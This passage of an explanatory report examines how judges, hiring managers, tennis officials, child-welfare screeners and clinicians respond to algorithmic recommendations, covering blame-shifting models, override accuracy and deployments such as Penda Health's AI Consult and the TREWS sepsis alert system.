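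The second comparison was between defendants just below and just above the cut-off. A defendant with a risk score of 13 is about as risky as one with a score of 14, but only the first got a recommendation for release. After the reform, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above it. Some of that gap arose because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high", and because defendants just above the cut-off more often had a felony conviction. But those differences already existed before the reform, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting it leaves 6.2 percentage points, which is about 40% of the 16% release rate for defendants with a score of 14.

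Both results are upper bounds. The law also required discussion of the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have started receiving the prediction at the same time as the recommendation. To estimate how many, Albright compared release rates on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 after it. If judges responded to the labels the same way in both periods, they were already using them in about 80% of cases before the reform (7.9 ÷ 9.9). Allowing for the other 20% reduces the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a rise of 30–40% for marginal cases.

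The 80% is uncertain because the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 is not statistically significant. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases, the same calculation would give a lower bound of about zero.

Albright also ran a check that doesn't depend on that estimate, looking at people accused of a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. A judge could see that they were low-risk without a label, but the share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This is the best evidence that judges responded to the recommendation itself.

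The study has weaknesses. The data cover less than three months before the reform, which is a short time for checking that the groups were following similar trends. The law was also about 150 pages long, and although Albright excluded offences for which police now had to issue a citation instead of arresting someone, other provisions could still have affected low-risk defendants more than high-risk ones.

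### How blame moves the threshold

Albright explains the result with a model of a judge who wants to avoid criticism. In simplified form, she releases a defendant without money bail when

p × M < D

where p is the predicted probability that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again, M is what that would cost the judge, and D is the cost to her of detaining someone.

Suppose D = 1 and M = 4. The judge releases defendants without money bail if their risk is below 25%. The legislature then recommends release, and she expects this to reduce her blame by a quarter if something goes wrong. M falls to 3, so the threshold rises to 33%. She would have required money bail from a defendant with a 30% risk before the recommendation, but now she releases him without it, even though his predicted risk hasn't changed.

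A small shift in blame can have a large effect on overrides. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 defendants, and the judge's own estimates of their risk are spread evenly between 20% and 40%. She would override 75 recommendations if M were 4, but only 33 if M were 3. Someone who saw only the override rate might conclude that she now trusted the tool or had stopped checking it.

Albright's full model multiplies D by the probability that money bail leads to detention, because some defendants pay and leave. If half the defendants pay, the thresholds in the example are 12.5% and 16.7%. The recommendation still raises the threshold by a third.

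M is likely to be large compared with D because, as Camner McKay points out, only lenient mistakes are visible. Everyone can see when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can prove that a person she detained would have behaved well. A judge who worries about her reputation therefore has a reason to be stricter than the law intends.

The simple model can't explain the Kentucky results if every judge has the same threshold. Release rates rose by 10 to 20 points at every score from 0 to 13, but judges who all had a threshold of 25% would already have been releasing the safest defendants. Judges must differ in how much they fear a mistake, or in how they assess the same defendant. A judge with M = 40 would require money bail from anyone whose risk was above 2.5%, which could include people with clean records. A 2018 American Constitution Society brief on reforms in Kentucky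 and Virginia found large differences in how closely judges followed the recommendations.

A recommendation to detain would have the opposite effect, because a judge who ignored it would be more exposed to blame. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a deadly crime. Critics complained, among other things, that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. If fear of such criticism raised M from 4 to 5, the threshold would fall from 25% to 20%.

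### Recommendation-dependent preferences

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, develop a more general theory. They assume that a mistake costs a person more if she made it against a recommendation. In the bail example, let A be the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved well, and B the cost of releasing someone who doesn't. Without a recommendation, the judge releases a defendant if the risk is no higher than A ÷ (A + B). With one, her threshold becomes:

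- A ÷ (A + B + extra cost of a wrong release), if the tool recommends detention
- (A + extra cost of a wrong detention) ÷ (A + B + extra cost of a wrong detention), if the tool recommends release

If A = 1 and B = 3, her threshold without a recommendation is 25%. When the tool recommends detention, an extra penalty of 1 for a wrong release lowers the threshold to 20%. When the tool recommends release, an extra penalty of 0.5 for a wrong detention raises it to 33%.

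This matches the shift in the Kentucky example, but for a different reason. In Albright's model, a wrong release is less bad for the judge if the legislature recommended release. In McLaughlin and Spiess's, a wrong detention is worse for the judge if he or she rejected advice to release. The Kentucky data can't show which explanation is right.

The extra penalty could come from an audit or public criticism. McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest a psychological source, since people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain and may judge losses against whatever the tool recommended. A judge could then feel worse about a mistake she made against advice even if nobody else knew about the advice.

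In this theory, people follow recommendations too often, especially when they are unsure. Someone who is certain of the answer expects no mistake and so no extra blame. Someone in doubt may follow the tool even though she has noticed something it doesn't take into account. This lowers both her wrong-override rate and her catch rate. A judge who is right 80% of the time by herself would do worse if she never dared to override a tool that is right 75% of the time.

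McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings, giving no recommendation leads to better results than even the best recommendation rule. As remedies, they propose reducing how often the algorithm gives the recommendation that people are too afraid to reject, and giving no recommendation when the algorithm is unsure.

Their basic model assumes that the person and the organisation agree about the costs of mistakes before the tool is introduced. But in Kentucky, the legislature evidently thought judges were requiring money bail too often. If legislators believed M should be 3 and judges acted as if M were 4, shifting a quarter of the blame would produce the threshold the legislators wanted. A legislature that wanted more detention could use the same method.

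### Umpires whom a machine can overrule

Tennis offers a way to study the fear of public error separately from the effect of advice. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a line call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye then shows the crowd where the ball landed. Officials make their call before they see Hawk-Eye's result, so it can't inform that call, but they know a challenge may expose a mistake to the crowd.

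Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 men's matches from before the challenge system with 589 from after it. Hawk-Eye recorded where balls landed in both periods, so the researchers could check calls even when nobody challenged them. After the system was introduced, the share of balls landing up to 20 mm out that officials wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls up to 20 mm inside the line, wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points.

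The rules suggest why officials called more close balls in. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the point is normally settled. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue. By calling more close balls in, officials made fewer of the more embarrassing wrong "out" calls but more wrong "in" calls. During matches, they also became more likely to call later close balls in after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call than after it confirmed one.

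Almog and colleagues found no sign that knowing the system would correct them made officials careless. For balls within 100 mm of the line, the overall error rate was 1.1 points lower with challenges, a difference that could be due to chance.

The tournaments did not adopt the system at random. When the researchers kept only tournaments observed both with and without it, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They also can't separate embarrassment from other explanations, such as officials learning from the corrections. Almog and colleagues cite two baseball studies that offer some support, since they also found changes in umpires' close calls. Major League Baseball introduced challenges to umpires' calls in 2026. According to *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026), umpires judge every pitch, but the automated system's ruling is final on those that players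 challenge.

### Is it really blame?

Albright compares two explanations for what happened in Kentucky. The recommendation may have given judges information, or it may have changed how a mistake would affect them. Most judges already used the risk levels, which is evidence against the first explanation but doesn't prove the second. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they respect the legislature, because it persuaded them that detention does more harm than they had thought, or because agreeing saved them from giving a reason. In the model, respect for the legislature and a changed view of detention could be changes in D rather than M, and nobody measured either one.

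Albright has also changed how she describes the results. In the March 2024 version, she reported a 50% rise for marginal cases and attributed it to "reputational cover". Her estimate fell to 40% in November 2024 and to 30–40% in April 2025. Her later abstract keeps that range but refers only to a change in "the cost of certain decisions", a broader claim that fits the evidence better.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of judicial elections, provides more direct evidence on blame. It found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Elections change how much criticism judges have to fear without changing the tool's recommendations, so this pattern fits the blame explanation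 well. But judges might also become stricter before an election without any tool.

Stevenson's 2018 study of the Kentucky reform, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, is harder to reconcile with a simple blame model, because it found that judges gradually returned to their old habits. Judges could still blame the legislature's recommendation, so under that model the effect should have lasted. Perhaps they found over time that the recommendation protected them less than they had hoped, or perhaps some of the early change came from the attention that surrounds any new law.

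The reform also had much less effect on detention than on bail decisions. The Intercept (2020) reported that release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the reform, close to Albright's figure. But the American Constitution Society brief concluded that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Both can be true, because many defendants given money bail pay it. If 15 more defendants in every 100 avoid money bail, but ten of them would have paid it, only five fewer go to jail.

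### What happens in tests where nobody bears the blame

In an experiment, a mistake usually only lowers the participant's score or payment. If wrongly releasing and wrongly detaining someone are penalized equally, she should release anyone whose risk is below 50%. A real judge who detains anyone whose risk is above 25% would detain a defendant with a 40% risk, while the participant would release him, even if they agreed about the risk and had the same tool.

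An experiment could therefore miss most of the recommendation's effect in Kentucky. Suppose researchers gave volunteers prepared cases with risk levels, then added a recommendation based on those levels. The volunteers might hardly change their decisions, because they would learn nothing new and have nobody to blame. If blame explains the real judges' response, the experiment would underestimate the recommendation's effect and probably overestimate how often judges would override it.

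Retrospective tests can't include this response either. Almog and colleagues calculated how many calls would be wrong if officials called balls as they did before Hawk-Eye arrived and Hawk-Eye corrected the same share of errors as it did in real matches. The result was 10.2 wrong calls per 100 balls near the line. With the calls that officials actually made under the challenge system, the figure was 9.0. The calculation therefore underestimated Hawk-Eye's benefit, but it would have overestimated it if a wrong "in" call were more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" call.

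Fear of blame could also make staff override more often than in a test. Almog and colleagues cite experiments in which people disregarded AI advice to protect their image, or used AI less when an evaluator could see them relying on it. A doctor may worry that colleagues will think she can't diagnose a patient without software. If her hospital holds her responsible for every wrong recommendation she accepts, following the tool doesn't protect her from blame. To predict whether staff will override more or less than in the test, a hospital needs to know whom its managers, patients and courts will blame for each kind of mistake.

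## When staff do override, are they usually right?

Giving staff more authority to override a tool improves decisions only if they use that authority well, and there is good evidence that many don't. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that people using a very accurate tool tend to do better than people working alone, but worse than the tool alone. One reason it gives is that people need to feel useful, so those responsible for a decision feel uneasy just approving the software's recommendation and change something. Several of its examples are simulations, such as baggage screening and sports betting, but studies of real decisions in courts and companies have also found that many overrides do harm.

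### The break-even condition

By the accuracy formula, overriding improves on the tool's own accuracy (a) only if staff reject more wrong recommendations than correct ones. In terms of the catch rate (c) and the wrong-override rate (w), that means

(1 − a)c > aw, which is the same as c ÷ w > a ÷ (1 − a)

If a tool is right 90% of the time, most overrides are justified only if staff reject wrong recommendations at more than nine times the rate at which they reject correct ones.

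| How often the tool is right | c must be more than this many times w | Catch rate needed if staff reject 2% of correct recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.18 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 1 | 2% |
| 75% | 3 | 6% |
| 90% | 9 | 18% |
| 95% | 19 | 38% |
| 99% | 99 | Impossible |

In the last row, staff would make decisions worse even if they caught all the tool's errors. Random overrides reject correct and wrong recommendations at the same rate, so they reduce accuracy whenever the tool is right more than half the time.

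### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

It is hard to measure c and w for bail judges. If a judge keeps someone in jail despite a recommendation to release him, nobody learns whether he would have come to court and stayed out of trouble. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) gets around this problem using 37,855 cases from a large US city in the mid-Atlantic region.

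The algorithm gave each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for the risk of a new arrest, about 16% of cases. The 62 judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, a judge might release 80 of 100 defendants, 12 of whom miss court or commit a new offence. If only 10 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge chose worse than the algorithm. Keeping the number of releases the same separates skill from leniency, so a judge who is stricter than the algorithm but agrees with it about who is riskiest gets the same result.

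The judge will have detained some of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores, so the outcomes for those detained are missing. To estimate them, the researchers relied on the rota that assigned judges to shifts. People arrested at the same time were assigned to judges almost at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone, so the misconduct rate among the people they released was close to the rate for defendants in general. The researchers fitted a line through all the judges' release and misconduct rates, extended it to a release rate of 100%, and estimated that 14.7% of defendants would commit misconduct if the judges released them all. They repeated the calculation for defendants below each cut-off on the risk score to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each release rate.

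An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, a relative increase of about 15%. Following the algorithm at the judges' existing release rates would have prevented about 300 offences a year. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random.

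The 90% figure seems fairly solid. It stayed at or above 87% when Angelova and colleagues relied less on the extended line, and was 91% when they gave more weight to more harmful offences. The law in this city also requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so misconduct is a fair measure of their decisions.

The 69% is much less certain. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of the judges. A rough calculation shows why the estimate is so uncertain. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. If the misconduct rate for all defendants is 14.7%, the people the judges detained would have had a rate of only about 9%, so the judges chose much worse than if they had detained people at random. But if the true rate for all defendants is one point higher, which is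 well within the margin of error, the people they detained would have had a rate of about 15%, close to the result of detaining people at random.

### What set the better judges apart

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They didn't override less often than the rest, and they had similar experience, politics and legal training. Judges who had worked in law enforcement were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, and no other background characteristic clearly mattered. The better judges also tended to produce smaller racial gaps in release.

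The better and weaker judges used the algorithm's inputs in nearly the same way, so the difference between them probably came from how they used information the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people with aggravating factors that did predict it.

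The weaker judges also reacted more to unrelated cases. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over their next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources when deciding whether to require money bail, and less on race.

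The data for each judge were noisy, so Angelova and colleagues put judges in the "high-skill" group unless there was at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the algorithm. Some judges in that group were therefore probably no better than the algorithm, which makes these comparisons less clear.

The better judges also ordered supervision 12.8 percentage points more often and drug or alcohol conditions 9.3 points more often. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, some of these judges' success came from the conditions they set for the people they released, not from predicting who was dangerous. A judge can order treatment without overriding a recommendation to release someone, so that part of their success would not be an argument for overrides.

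### Managers who overrode a hiring test

Overrides also tended to do harm in *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017), a study of 15 companies that hired people for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. Turnover was a serious problem because the median worker left after 99 days, the first weeks of which were spent in paid training. The companies introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and new workers then stayed about 25% longer.

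Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. Hoffman and colleagues counted an override when a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one without a job, or hired a red applicant ahead of either. On average, managers made 22% of the overrides possible given their applicants.

Workers hired by managers whose override rate was one standard deviation higher stayed 6–7% less time, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. This is the opposite of what we would expect if managers overrode only when an interview had taught them something useful.

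Some of the applicants whom managers passed over got a job at the same company in a later month, which allowed a more direct comparison with the people hired ahead of them. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer than the person hired, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when managers had hired a red applicant, the green applicants they passed over stayed 14% longer and the yellow applicants 12% longer.

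The records did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned her down would appear to have overridden the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as jobs, when such a mix-up is less likely. A manager might also prefer a fast worker who leaves early to a slow one who stays. The researchers could measure output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and found no sign that managers who overrode more got more productive workers.

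The test was not especially accurate. Among workers who had left, those with a green rating had stayed only 12 days longer than those with a yellow one. Managers still did worse when they relied on their own judgement. Hoffman and colleagues caution that managers may have more useful knowledge about applicants for complex jobs.

### When the Allegheny tool showed the wrong scores

The child-welfare department in Allegheny County provides some of the best evidence for letting staff override. Its screening tool began operating in August 2016. The version used then scored each child on a 20-point scale for the risk of having to leave home and the risk of another report, and the screener saw the highest score for any child. If the score for leaving home was 18 or more, the default was to investigate, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to reject it.

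For some time after the launch, a fault made the software read some of the information about families as zero, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score. Deliberately showing wrong scores to people who are deciding whether a child is in danger would be unethical, but De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the accident to find out whether screeners had noticed the errors. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners saw and the decisions they made up to December 2017, excluding cases where the law required an investigation or one was already open.

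The screeners often acted as if they had seen the right score. When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of the families whose score was too low and about 30% of those whose score was correct or too high. They investigated 66% of the families with a default flag, but 57% of those flagged because of an incorrect score.

Screeners were more likely to reject a wrong flag than a right one, but probably not by enough for their overrides to improve accuracy. A flag counts as wrong here if the recalculated score would not have triggered it. By that measure, screeners rejected 43% of the wrong flags and 34% of all flags. Overrides improve accuracy only if most of them are right, and for that, more than about 40% of the flags would have had to be wrong. The true share was probably much lower, since most of the displayed scores were correct or very close.

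Even when the score is correct, an investigation may not be the right decision. The call may describe nothing alarming, or staff may have investigated the family recently. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the department doesn't expect screeners to always follow the score. Some overrides counted as mistakes here may have been good decisions.

The results of the investigations give some support to the screeners' judgment. Among investigated families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, but for only 15% of the others. The share of investigations that led to no services also fell from 63% before the tool to 56% afterwards, while the department still investigated about 45% of reports. But we have no comparable results for families the screeners turned away, so we can't tell how often an override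 left a child in danger.

The comparison may also be flawed because the researchers recalculated the scores later, and information about the adults in a case can change as the case goes on. If an investigation turned up new information that raised the recalculated score, the original score would look too low, and the screener would seem to have been right to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores much less than the fault did. But the changes might help explain why screeners seemed so good at spotting scores that were too low, yet noticed overly high scores only in the top range.

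In an earlier draft of their study of judges, Angelova and colleagues also point out that the Allegheny analysis can't show how much screeners' discretion changed the accuracy of decisions. To apply the judge study's method there, researchers would need to compare screeners who received similar calls. According to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), different kinds of calls come in at different times, so the calls a screener gets depend on her shift.

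The screeners also had an unusually good chance of catching these errors, because they could look up the records the software had misread and see the correct information in the county's database. If the software had read the records correctly and still made a poor prediction, they would have found nothing in the database to show the problem.

### Information, time and feedback

Overrides are more likely to help when staff know something the tool doesn't. The bail judges had little chance to learn anything new. They usually decided before the hearing, from the same report that contained the algorithm's recommendation, and the hearing generally lasted less than five minutes. Allegheny's screeners, by contrast, knew what the caller had said and could search the family's records.

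De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that time to look at the records and experience of making decisions before the tool existed both helped the screeners. It isn't clear that people who had always worked with a score would do as well. The tool gave no reasons for its scores, and the researchers can't say whether reasons would have helped. Screeners might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have trusted the explanation and stopped checking the database.

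Feedback could help staff learn which of their reasons for overriding are good, but the judges and hiring managers got little. When police arrested a released defendant for a serious violent crime, the judge who heard the new case was usually not the one who had released him. The hiring managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular information about defendants who committed misconduct after release. That would probably help, but judges would still not learn about the people they had detained unnecessarily, so they could respond by detaining more.

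The evidence from medicine is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues in which many of the doctors who departed from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation did no better than if they had chosen at random. They also cite a 2022 study by Finkelstein and colleagues, which found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. This may be because doctors know when a guideline doesn't fit, or because they are overconfident about their own health.

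Overrides of drug alerts are difficult to score because an override can be right even when the alert is accurate. Suppose software warns a doctor that two drugs interact, and she overrides the alert because she already knows this and has ordered blood tests to watch for problems. If she was too busy to record her reasoning in the patient's notes, her sensible decision would look careless to someone reviewing them later.

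The better and weaker bail judges had similar override rates, so a court couldn't have told them apart by how often they overrode, and an order to cut overrides would have restricted both groups equally. Outcomes may not be enough to identify the better judges either. The judges in the study had about 600 cases each on average, but Angelova and colleagues still found most individual results too imprecise to say reliably how well a particular judge had done. A hospital that wanted to give only its best nurses more freedom to override would have a similar problem.

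### Do the findings about judges apply to nurses?

A nurse often works with a less accurate tool than a judge does. If only 15% of alerts are correct, as in the earlier ward example, even dismissing them at random would meet the break-even condition, because it counts both kinds of error equally. If missing a patient in danger is k times as bad as a wasted trip to the bedside, the condition becomes

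c ÷ w > k × a ÷ (1 − a)

If k is 50, nurses must reject false alerts at nearly nine times the rate for correct ones. The requirement is about the same for a tool that is right 90% of the time when both kinds of error are equally bad.

Nurses may have a better chance of meeting it, because they are often diagnosing something that is already true rather than predicting what someone will do, a distinction De-Arteaga and colleagues make. A nurse who doubts an alert about internal bleeding can examine the patient and order a test, but a judge has no similar way to check whether a defendant will come to court next month. Wrong overrides by judges and hiring managers may reflect how hard it is to predict behaviour more than the quality of professional judgement in general.

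The judges also had full authority to override, while a nurse may have to refuse an instruction or persuade a doctor. These obstacles tend to stop her from acting on weaker doubts, so her overrides may be right more often than a judge's. Even an excellent record wouldn't show that she should have more freedom to override, because the extra overrides would tend to come from weaker doubts and would probably be right less often than the ones she already makes.

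## What did the deployments that worked do differently?

Clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, have reported better results with AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes. So have US hospitals with TREWS, which warns doctors and nurses about sepsis, and a Swedish breast-screening programme with the software in the MASAI trial, which helps decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Staff could disagree with the tool in all three, but also in many services that did badly, so formal authority can't explain the results. The services differed more in how much work the tool added or removed and in what managers did when staff ignored it.

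### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship and often has no senior colleague to ask. The clinics use AI Consult, which checks the officer's notes during the visit using GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one officer, Njeri, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant, and a specialist then confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits the tool and says that on any other day she would have sent the child home.

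Officers had to click a button to run an earlier version of the tool, and they used it in about 60% of visits, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). In January 2025, Penda replaced it with a version that runs automatically whenever an officer completes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, and moves on. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell means moderate concerns that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that she must acknowledge before changing or keeping her decision.

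Penda had considered running the check only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. In testing, officers had often explained the plan to the patient by then and were uncomfortable taking it back. Running the check earlier made the advice easier to act on without changing the model's accuracy.

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. It ran silently for the others, so managers could see which alerts those officers would have received. The study covered 106 officers and nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which officers had the tool, rated the written records of 5,666 visits. The table shows how much less often the panel found errors in visits handled by officers with the tool, with 95% confidence intervals.

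| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Investigations | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The later figures mean that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

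The raters saw only what the officers wrote, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes. If an officer asked about a symptom but didn't record it, a rater might count an error, and a prompt to record it would remove that error without changing the patient's care. This probably matters most for history-taking, where the reduction was largest. Korom and colleagues also had two language models rate the visits, and by those ratings the tool reduced treatment errors by 19–22%. They acknowledge that this effect may be larger because a language model had already been assessing the officers' notes.

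OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters.

### Coaching, faster alerts and feedback

In the first month, officers ended between 35% and 40% of visits with an unresolved red alert, and the rate was only slightly lower for those who had the tool. Penda calls this the "left in red" rate. Its managers reviewed the alerts, judged most of them good and set out to learn why officers weren't acting on them.

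One cause was delay. Managers watching officers at work found that the system had slowed as more people used it, and engineers brought the average response time below three seconds. Penda also rewrote the model's instructions so that it stopped asking for tests the clinics couldn't do and details officers didn't normally collect. Some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so coaches taught them to write during the visit. Respected colleagues at each clinic gave weekly coaching, and managers showed each officer her left-in-red rate and how it ranked against her peers'.

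The rate then fell to 20% for officers with the tool and stayed at 40% for the others. The share of visits with a red alert at the first check also fell, from 45% to 35%, but stayed at 45–50% in the comparison group. Officers seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them, though some may have learned what to write to avoid an alert.

These remedies overlapped, so we can't tell which of them worked. The randomised comparison also can't separate the tool's effect from the coaching's, because officers with the tool got both. Being taught to write notes during the visit might improve the notes even without AI. Korom and colleagues describe the tool's effect as significantly greater once the coaching began, but their intervals are too wide to show this for diagnosis or treatment. A rough calculation gives P = 0.07 for the change in the effect on treatment, and the effect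 on investigations got smaller. The fall in the left-in-red rate is better evidence that officers changed their behaviour.

Penda's ranking, like naviHealth's 1% target, rewarded staff for closely following the software. Penda at least had evidence that the alerts were usually good, and it used the ranking for coaching and recognition. But when the final alert about a diagnosis was red, the raters found a diagnostic error in only 46% of visits, so an officer determined to ignore no alerts would probably change some sound diagnoses. The ranking also had little effect on the officers who ignored the most alerts, whose rates worsened again towards the end.

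Penda did not reduce the officers' workload to give them time for the alerts. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At those rates, an officer who saw patients without a break would see about a fifth fewer with the tool.

### What happened to the patients

The ratings don't show whether patients recovered sooner. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial at Penda's clinics from April to July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The main analysis included 103 officers and 9,347 patients. The researchers counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

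Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of those in the other group.

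Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, an ambitious target when 98% of patients already avoid one. They estimate that the tool's true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is quite possible. Return visits are also an imperfect measure of good care. In the earlier study, patients who received inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicine), perhaps because they had received the medicine they wanted.

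The trial did find better records when officers used the tool. The odds of experts giving a diagnosis or treatment plan a higher rating were about 70% greater. However, officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the records may have improved more than the care. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) announced the results with a headline based on these ratings.

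A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of these decisions unjustified, so at least 484 of those involved following the advice fully or partly. Some officers may have done the easy part of an alert's advice, such as adding a test, and left a poor prescription unchanged.

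With alerts this good, care would probably have been worse if officers had been more willing to override them. The trial added no incentives to follow the tool, and adherence was far from complete, so we can't tell whether patients would have done better with more coaching. Some officers in the comparison group may also have learned from the tool during the earlier rollout, which ended days before the trial began. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, which eases one worry about workload.

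### TREWS and the three-hour comparison

TREWS, developed at Johns Hopkins University, monitors hospital records for signs of sepsis. It is the system behind the earlier finding that patients got antibiotics sooner when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Adams and colleagues (2022) also found that those patients died less often than patients whose alerts were confirmed later, dismissed or never answered. The relative difference was 18%, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*.

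All the patients in this comparison had sepsis and had triggered an alert, but nobody had randomly assigned them to a quick or slow response. Suppose 1,000 such patients arrive on quiet shifts, when 11% die, and another 1,000 on busy shifts, when 18% die because nurses have less time for everyone. Clinicians confirm 80% of alerts within three hours on quiet shifts and 40% on busy ones. Even if confirming an alert had no effect, 13.3% of the patients with a prompt confirmation would die, compared with 16.3% of the others, an 18% relative difference caused entirely by workload.

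These numbers are invented, but the researchers' adjustment for patients' symptoms and severity wouldn't remove this kind of effect. Clear cases could also exaggerate the benefit, because clinicians would have treated them quickly anyway. But clinicians may respond fastest to the patients closest to death, which would make the alerts look less useful than they are.

Later descriptions omit these qualifications. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a "trial". HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* presents the 18%, a difference between two groups of flagged patients, as a fall in sepsis mortality across broader use in the United States, which is a much larger claim.

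The evidence that staff paid attention to TREWS is better. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports 31,591 alerts in 469,419 hospital encounters, or about 7%. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of these alerts, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. By contrast, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a health system whose staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023.

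The developers had changed TREWS in response to clinicians' comments so that it waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. This probably removed many false alarms but delayed warnings for some patients. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* credits much of the system's success to such cooperation with staff, but acknowledges that the two products also differed in their data, targets and institutional support.

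The alerts may be less accurate now. The FDA cleared a commercial version from Bayesian Health on 30 April 2026 (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). According to Innolitics (2026), only 11.7% of its flags were correct in a validation study of 7,732 encounters at four hospitals, where about 3% of encounters involved sepsis. That is close to the figure for Epic's first model. It isn't directly comparable with the 38%, which covered only alerts that staff had evaluated and depended on their judgement of who had sepsis. Still, a hospital that buys the product shouldn't assume that more than a third of its alerts will be right.

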